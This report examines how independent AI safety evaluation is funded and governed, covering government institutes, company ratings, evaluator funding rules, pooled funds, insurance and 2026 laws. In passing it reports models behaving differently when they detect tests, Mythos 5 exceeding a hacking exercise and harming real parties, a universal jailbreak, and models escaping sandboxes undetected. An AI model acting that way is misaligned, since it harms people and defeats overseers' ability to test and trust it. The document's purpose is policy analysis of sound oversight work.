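Models often behave better when they are aware of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test, and less common when they added it. But awareness may sometimes make a model behave worse. In July 2026, the UK institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs,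 affecting real people and organisations.

The institute's researchers then repeated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated as part of the test. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model appears to think the situation is simulated.

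XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that newer models behaved better in this exercise, but that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of the test. A ranking of the models would depend on the answer, because better training should also protect customers, while good behaviour only during tests would not.

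Hiding the evaluator's identity from the company does not prevent a model from detecting a test, because the task itself can reveal it through invented company names, implausibly convenient evidence or a file containing the marking scheme. Volkswagen's software likewise responded to test conditions, regardless of who was running the test.

Testers can try to write tasks that look like ordinary work, but records of real use are the best material, and testers usually have to work inside the developer to see them. Testers can also look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights can be downloaded, but testing a closed model this way requires the developer's permission. Apollo Research (2026) expects test awareness to become harder to detect as models get better at concealing it.

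### Government testers

The British and American governments each have an institute that tests AI models, and both institutes rely on developers for access to closed models before release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the institute tests models independently, before and after release, and works closely with companies to strengthen their safeguards. This help gives developers a reason to grant access, but the institute may then be judging safeguards it helped to improve.

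An institute can do little once its early access to a model runs out, as a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed in April 2026. Before the release, AISI's experts spent six hours attacking the model's safeguards against hacking and found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets round them for a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. But AISI could not check the final version properly, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

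Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. He acknowledged that they might be sound and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring requests. AISI could have tested the public service after the release, but by then criminals could also have exploited any weakness.

The same evaluation compared GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Mythos model, which an anonymous tester could not have done because Anthropic had not released Mythos. AISI found GPT-5.5 the most capable model it had tested on individual hacking tasks. Transformer judged it about as capable as Mythos, or slightly less so, at carrying out a whole attack.

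AISI publishes findings that embarrass developers, as its reports on Mythos 5 show, but it doesn't always name the developer. In its December report on monitoring, it tested whether models could escape from a simulated "sandbox" (an environment that restricts what they can do) without setting off an alarm. In the least secure sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts and a model codenamed DERWENT in 32%. AISI did not disclose who made DERWENT, so customers can't use the result to choose between products.

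Even if the name were known, the ranking would be uncertain, because these percentages leave out runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the least secure sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of runs there (0.36 × 0.45). If DERWENT refused in 20% of its runs there, it escaped undetected in about 26%, which would reverse the ranking.

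The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, has published several comparisons of Chinese and American models. In 2025, it tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better on nearly all of them, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI also found the DeepSeek models far more vulnerable to jailbreaks and to hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of a model that is working for someone else. The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

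NIST announced these results with a statement from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". Consumer testers would be unlikely to accept a laboratory whose parent organisation wanted one side to win. CAISI takes no money from the companies it compares, but it is part of a department that promotes American industry. CAISI also chose the measures, and one of them, agreement with Chinese government narratives, was likely to count against Chinese models. Measuring this is reasonable, but a neutral comparison might also have measured how often each model repeated inaccurate American narratives.

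The institute's technical findings are more balanced than Lutnick's statement. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. Each estimate suits the organisation that made it, but the two may also measure different things. METR, which has no ties to DeepSeek, had estimated that the earlier R1 model was about seven months behind.

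A weaker model may be safer. NIST reported that in a simulated attack on a company's network, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. A comparison between countries would favour the American models, but a safety ranking would count the lower score in Kimi K3's favour. Safeguards complicate the ranking, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, while the developer of a closed model can keep them.

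The US government can test downloadable Chinese models without asking anyone and publish whatever it finds, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed American model before release. It could therefore be more candid about foreign companies than about domestic ones, even if its staff treat every model alike. Its published comparisons don't show whether this has happened.

### Ratings of companies

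Some organisations rate the companies instead of testing their models. The best known of these ratings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its July edition graded nine developers on 37 indicators, such as how well they test for dangerous abilities and whether they protect whistleblowers. The institute collected public documents, news reports and published benchmark results, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4.

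| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more evidence, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. The institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

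An index like this needs no access to models, so developers can't threaten to withdraw access, but they still decide what most of the evidence contains. The raters also have their own views. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. The experts set their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed that Z.ai was better than Alibaba Cloud or whether one generous grade put Z.ai ahead.

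## Who pays for AI evaluation and proposals to change it

Most of the safety tests that AI developers cite are their own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and risks at release. The study traced each evaluation to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers had run 68% of the 519 evaluations internally. The average card cited about seven evaluations, about two of them run by outsiders.

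The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Outside evaluators got their money from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and this funding was more concentrated than chance would explain. A few donors could therefore increase or reduce the amount of outside testing by changing their priorities.

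The study could count only what companies, evaluators and funders disclose. If developers had left out another 40 outside evaluations, perhaps because the results were bad, the true internal share would be 63%. Developers probably also run many internal tests that they don't report, and counting those would raise the share. The count also gives an automated benchmark the same weight as an investigation that takes weeks, so it doesn't show how much outsiders contributed to what the public knows.

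### What evaluators accept from developers

Evaluators disagree about what they can safely accept from the companies they test. METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) refuse cash from developers, while Apollo Research generally asks to be paid. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI as a nonprofit in January 2026.

| Evaluator | Developers' cash | Free model use or computing | Other rules and income |
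|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it | Accepts it | Refuses gifts from frontier AI companies' employees |
| AVERI | Refuses it | Accepts credits from six companies | Refuses executives' gifts but has accepted other employees' |
| Apollo Research | Generally charges a market rate | Gets computing power in its OpenAI pilot | Refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates |
| Transluce | Takes none for its OpenAI pilot | OpenAI covers the pilot's computing costs | Earns about 20% of its funding and relies on donors |

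METR is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. Its rule on donations from AI companies' employees used to be looser. In an earlier appeal for donations, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it would accept money from individual employees, though not from senior decision-makers, if this stayed below half of its funding. METR still uses a lot of free model access for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. If a company withdrew that access, METR would have to pay for it or do less.

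AVERI's policy is similar, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. It accepts credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. In summer 2026, it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without payment, on prompts Google could not see. But AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and the partners published the method without a safety score, so customers got no result they could use.

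In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research explains why it charges for evaluations. It thinks evaluators deserve fair pay and will generally ask for it until better funding arrangements exist. It rejects fees that depend on the outcome and bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. These rules remove the reward for a particular finding, but a developer who dislikes the finding can still hire another evaluator next time.

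Fairness is another argument for charging developers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for consulting to avoid subsidising private companies. It caps developers' share of its annual revenue at 10%, so losing all that income would hurt but not close it. The cap also limits how widely this funding model can be used, because every $1 million from developers requires at least $9 million from elsewhere.

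Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* describes donations as a way to support the organisation until earned income can sustain it, and to let it put the public interest first when that conflicts with commercial incentives. This protection will weaken if paid work grows much faster than donations, depending on who the customers are. Publishing a list of customers at least lets readers judge that risk. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists paid work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI.

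Donors can have a stake in developers too. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has directed about $7 billion since 2014, overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune. The technology news site TNW reported that the next tier of money comes from shares in the two AI companies whose systems the recipients examine. It cited a projection of about $37 billion a year in new giving. Suppose a foundation holds $100 million of a developer's shares and gives an evaluator $2 million. If a bad report lowers the share price by 5%, the foundation loses $5 million, more than the grant. METR's rule covers gifts from a company's employees, but a foundation that owns the company's shares has a similar interest.

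Funding rules do little to address friendships and career ties between evaluators and developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. The two groups often share networks and ideas about which risks matter, so they may also overlook the same things. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between evaluators and developers in either direction. However, a long cooling-off period would make jobs at evaluators such as METR less attractive. METR recruits people who might otherwise work for developers, and Barnes called hiring its central constraint.

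### Direct payment and pooled funds

Proposals to change who pays for evaluation differ in who selects the evaluator and who can stop paying.

| Proposal | Who selects the evaluator | Who can stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment under a contract | Developer | Developer, when the contract ends |
| Voluntary industry fund | The fund | Any member company |
| Compulsory industry fund | The fund | Nobody, unless the law changes |
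| Government grants or institutes | Government | Government |
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Developer, by switching verifiers |
| Compulsory insurance | Usually the insurer | Developer, by switching insurers |

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the evaluator directly, as Anthropic does with Accenture. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has not taken a position on whether developers should do this. In its 2025 report, it calls for "sustainable funding models" without choosing one, but it does expect developers to decide when to bring assessors in and how deep the work should go.

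Contracts can reduce the pressure on evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and standard terms that stop companies from choosing whichever auditor is likely to favour them. A long contract also helps, but mostly at the start. An evaluator with a five-year contract has much more to fear from the developer in the fifth year, when they are discussing renewal, than in the first.

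A pooled fund takes the choice of assessor away from the developer. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed that leading companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was then between $10 million and $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. Brundage has suggested a similar rule, that "auditees can pay but not select".

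If the fund is voluntary, its members can leave. If one company provides a third of the money, the fund's managers will know this when they choose who evaluates that company. Meta faced a similar problem when it set up its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts. Meta put $130 million into a trust and cannot take the money back, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

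Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make contributions compulsory. An administrator independent of the companies and evaluators would assign an evaluator to each company under published rules. The company could object if it documented that the evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but it could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would get paid for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat. The plan closely resembles the Gujarat experiment, in which the combination of assigning auditors, paying them centrally and rechecking their work cut false reports by about 80%.

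Even so, every company that contributes to a pooled fund would benefit from easier tests, so competitors could lobby together for weak methods. More unsafe models would then pass, even if the tests still ranked models correctly.

A compulsory fund that both assigns and pays AI evaluators would also go further than its precedents. American public companies must pay fees that support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Kalkar and colleagues use as a model. But those fees pay for supervising auditors, and companies still choose their own auditors. Drug companies pay fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their trials, but they still run or commission the trials.

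### Public money

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund AI tests as a public good, as they fund national measurement laboratories. The institutes running the tests would publish their methods and report regularly, and the law would protect them from influence by the companies they test. A developer then couldn't choose its evaluator or withhold the evaluator's fee.

But a minister or legislature could do both. A government may want its own country's companies to win, as the US Commerce Secretary's remarks about "American vs. adversary AI" suggested. It may also rely on a developer for military or public services, or cut an institute's budget after an embarrassing report. A levy at a rate fixed by law would be harder to cut than a yearly grant, but the government would still appoint the people who spend it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest keeping the body that supervises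 evaluators outside government in some circumstances, because of political shifts, funding restrictions and salary limits.

Mixing public and private money can make an institution less dependent on either. The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, is funded by the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Two committees work independently of these sponsors, one overseeing the research and the other reviewing the results. Either sponsor could presumably still reduce its contribution, however. The comparison with AI evaluation is also imperfect, because air pollution researchers don't usually need a carmaker's permission to examine an unreleased product.

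Short grants create a different problem. An evaluator with a one-year grant might compare two models well but have nobody left to repeat the test after both have changed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation in Africa, found that project funding can produce good individual studies but not a lasting ability to test. Retesting models after each update requires a permanent team and computing power. Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years but, on the public record, no computing resources of its own.

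### Licensed verifiers

Several American proposals rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems. The government would decide what level of safety it wants, and the verifiers would compete to certify that developers meet it. Supporters argue that specialists can keep technical standards up to date more easily than a government agency. Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned the idea into model legislation, accepts no corporate donations. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, it acknowledges that independent evaluation is still a young field and falls short of what AI needs.

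The main danger is that licensed verifiers will compete by being lenient. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* notes that under current proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Licensing keeps out unqualified firms, but qualified ones still want repeat business. Chile's car inspection stations also had government approval when competition led them to pass more cars.

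Supervisors could counter this by rechecking verifiers' work. Suppose they recheck one evaluation in ten and notice undue leniency half the time, so a lenient verifier has a 5% chance of being caught. If leniency would bring the verifier an extra $2 million in business, it would be unprofitable only if losing its licence cost the verifier more than $40 million. A small firm may not have that much to lose, so supervisors would need to check often or stop developers from choosing their verifiers.

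Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues want quality checks on both randomly selected evaluations and the most consequential ones. Lawsuits could provide another deterrent, but a federal discussion draft from June 2026 would give verifiers immunity except for wilful misconduct. This would protect strict verifiers from being sued by developers, but it would also protect careless verifiers from being sued by people harmed by models they had approved.

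### Insurers with money at risk

The AI Frontiers essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a model's dangers has to pay when the model causes harm, so it has a reason to want an accurate evaluation. A developer could still look for a cheaper insurer, but the new insurer would take on the same risk. Koivula and Tlaie mention an early example of safety inspection developing alongside insurance. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection organisations.

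Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, and each explosion did limited damage. AI insurers may have neither advantage. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and the insurer's liability stops at $1 billion. The insurer's expected payout is $10 million a year, while the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A test that led the developer to halve the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $5 million to the insurer. The insurer would therefore spend much too little on testing for the worst disasters.

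Insurance also works only if courts would hold the developer liable and the policy covers the harm. Some insurers evidently want less exposure to AI risks, since Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding them. Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks may be too global and interconnected to insure in the way the motor industry's risks are insured.

Insurers might nonetheless assess models well for common harms, such as bad financial advice or leaked customer data, because they would soon learn from claims which models cause them. Customers would learn this only if insurers published their findings or prices. Even then, one developer might pay higher premiums than another because it has more users or faces more lawsuits, rather than because its model is less safe.

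### What current rules require

As Dave and colleagues note, the United States had federal reporting requirements for AI developers until 2025. The main rules on outside evaluators now come from states, the European Union and voluntary promises.

| Rule | Dates | Whose systems need outside evaluation | What it requires about independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies |
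| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026, with designation of evaluators by 2028 | Nobody's | Evaluators must show independence to earn state designation |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Signatories', in specified situations | Evaluators must be qualified and independent, with adequate access and time |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, with auditors hired by 31 December | Six companies that volunteered | Auditors must come from outside the company |

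Illinois has the strictest American rule, which will require developers to commission an audit every year and publish a high-level summary. But if the developer hires and pays the auditor, somebody will have to decide what it means for the auditor to be "financially independent." The term could rule out auditors who own shares in the developer, those who get a large part of their income from it, or anyone who takes its fee. On the last reading, developers could comply only if a third party passed the money to the auditor.

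Sources disagree about whether California's SB 813 became law. According to AI Frontiers, the bill failed. The version it describes would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a body that the state attorney general had accredited. Kalkar and colleagues list SB 813 as enacted, with the state's Government Operations Agency in charge, so AI Frontiers may have been describing an earlier version. Kalkar and colleagues say the law lets evaluators earn a state designation but doesn't require any developer to hire an evaluator. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

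Connecticut is also trying out voluntary verification. Under a law passed in May 2026, the state can approve up to five organisations to check AI systems against the state's standards. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives developers a reason to take part and to choose whichever organisation is easiest to satisfy. Virginia has only commissioned a study of the idea.

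According to AVERI, as MINT Research reported, developers that sign the European code must make sure that qualified independent evaluators have adequate access, information and time. Payment rules alone don't ensure this, since an evaluator with secure funding can still run out of time. The code does not put a public body in charge of choosing the evaluator.

Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they have to meet those standards. Kalkar and colleagues regard the accord as self-regulation, because a voluntary agreement leaves companies free to choose and pay their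 evaluators.

A stronger proposal, the FRONTIER AI Act, was introduced in Congress in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to have their risk management checked every six months by verifiers that the Commerce Department licenses. As of 4 December it had not become law, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

None of these measures appears to require results that customers could compare across developers. An Illinois auditor could check how one company handles catastrophic risks while another auditor used different methods to check its rival. Each might publish an accurate summary without showing which company was safer. The Frontier Model Forum wants more standard methods so that results from different assessors can be compared, but this is an industry goal rather than a legal duty.

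Kalkar and colleagues' plan would also do little for someone choosing between two models. Each evaluation would produce a public statement about one system in one use, which they warn against applying to a whole brand. They would publish wider lessons only in anonymous, combined form. Their caution is reasonable, because a model that works safely as a tutor may not be safe for screening job applicants. But a fund that chose the evaluators could also pay one laboratory to put several developers' models through the same test for the same use, and publish the results by name.

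### Could readers pay for AI testing?

Consumer organisations avoid many of these problems because readers pay for most of their work. A tester with millions of subscribers can upset any one company without risking much of its income. Whether subscriptions could also fund AI evaluation depends partly on how much the testing costs.

Published budgets suggest that specialised staff are the largest known expense. AVERI was seeking $13 million to employ 14 people for two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). That is about $460,000 per person per year, including any other costs in the budget. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, though it may spend the money over several years.

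Consumer Reports' income from subscriptions and other sales comes to about $45 a year for each of its 4.6 million members. At that rate, funding AVERI's budget of $6.5 million a year would take about 144,000 subscribers, and raising $71 million a year would take about 1.6 million. If Anthropic and Accenture spend $2 billion between them over five years under their plan, matching that would take $400 million a year from nearly 9 million subscribers, almost twice Consumer Reports' membership.

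A smaller programme that tested only released models looks affordable. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between leading laboratories' releases. If nine developers each released six models a year, a tester would have 54 to cover. Consumer Reports has an annual testing budget of more than $30 million, or about $3,000 for each product it tests. The same budget would provide roughly $560,000 per model, enough to pay for a little over a year of one AVERI employee's time. The tester would also have to pay to use the models, which developers now let METR do for free.

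Finding enough subscribers may be harder than keeping costs down. Consumer Reports' members get advice about thousands of products, from cars to washing machines, and may join for help with one expensive purchase. Someone choosing between two chatbots can often try both for little or nothing. News sites and chatbots can also repeat a published ranking, so readers may not need to subscribe to learn it.

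Readers also have less reason to pay for tests of dangers that mostly threaten other people. A parent may pay to learn whether a chatbot gives children harmful advice, but an ordinary customer gains little from knowing whether it would help a stranger attack a power station. Finding and fixing that danger benefits everyone, including people who never subscribed. Publicly funded tests would avoid this problem but would depend on the government.

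Businesses might pay more than households. In one survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business. Ten thousand businesses each paying $3,000 a year would raise $30 million annually. Businesses would probably want to know about errors, security and reliability in their own work, which developers' tests of catastrophic risks may not cover. Some would already have built products on a particular model and might not welcome a low rating for it.

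Subscribers could plausibly fund a laboratory that compares the models people can already use. Unreleased models and training records are not for sale, so to examine those the laboratory would still need the developer's agreement or a law that compels access.
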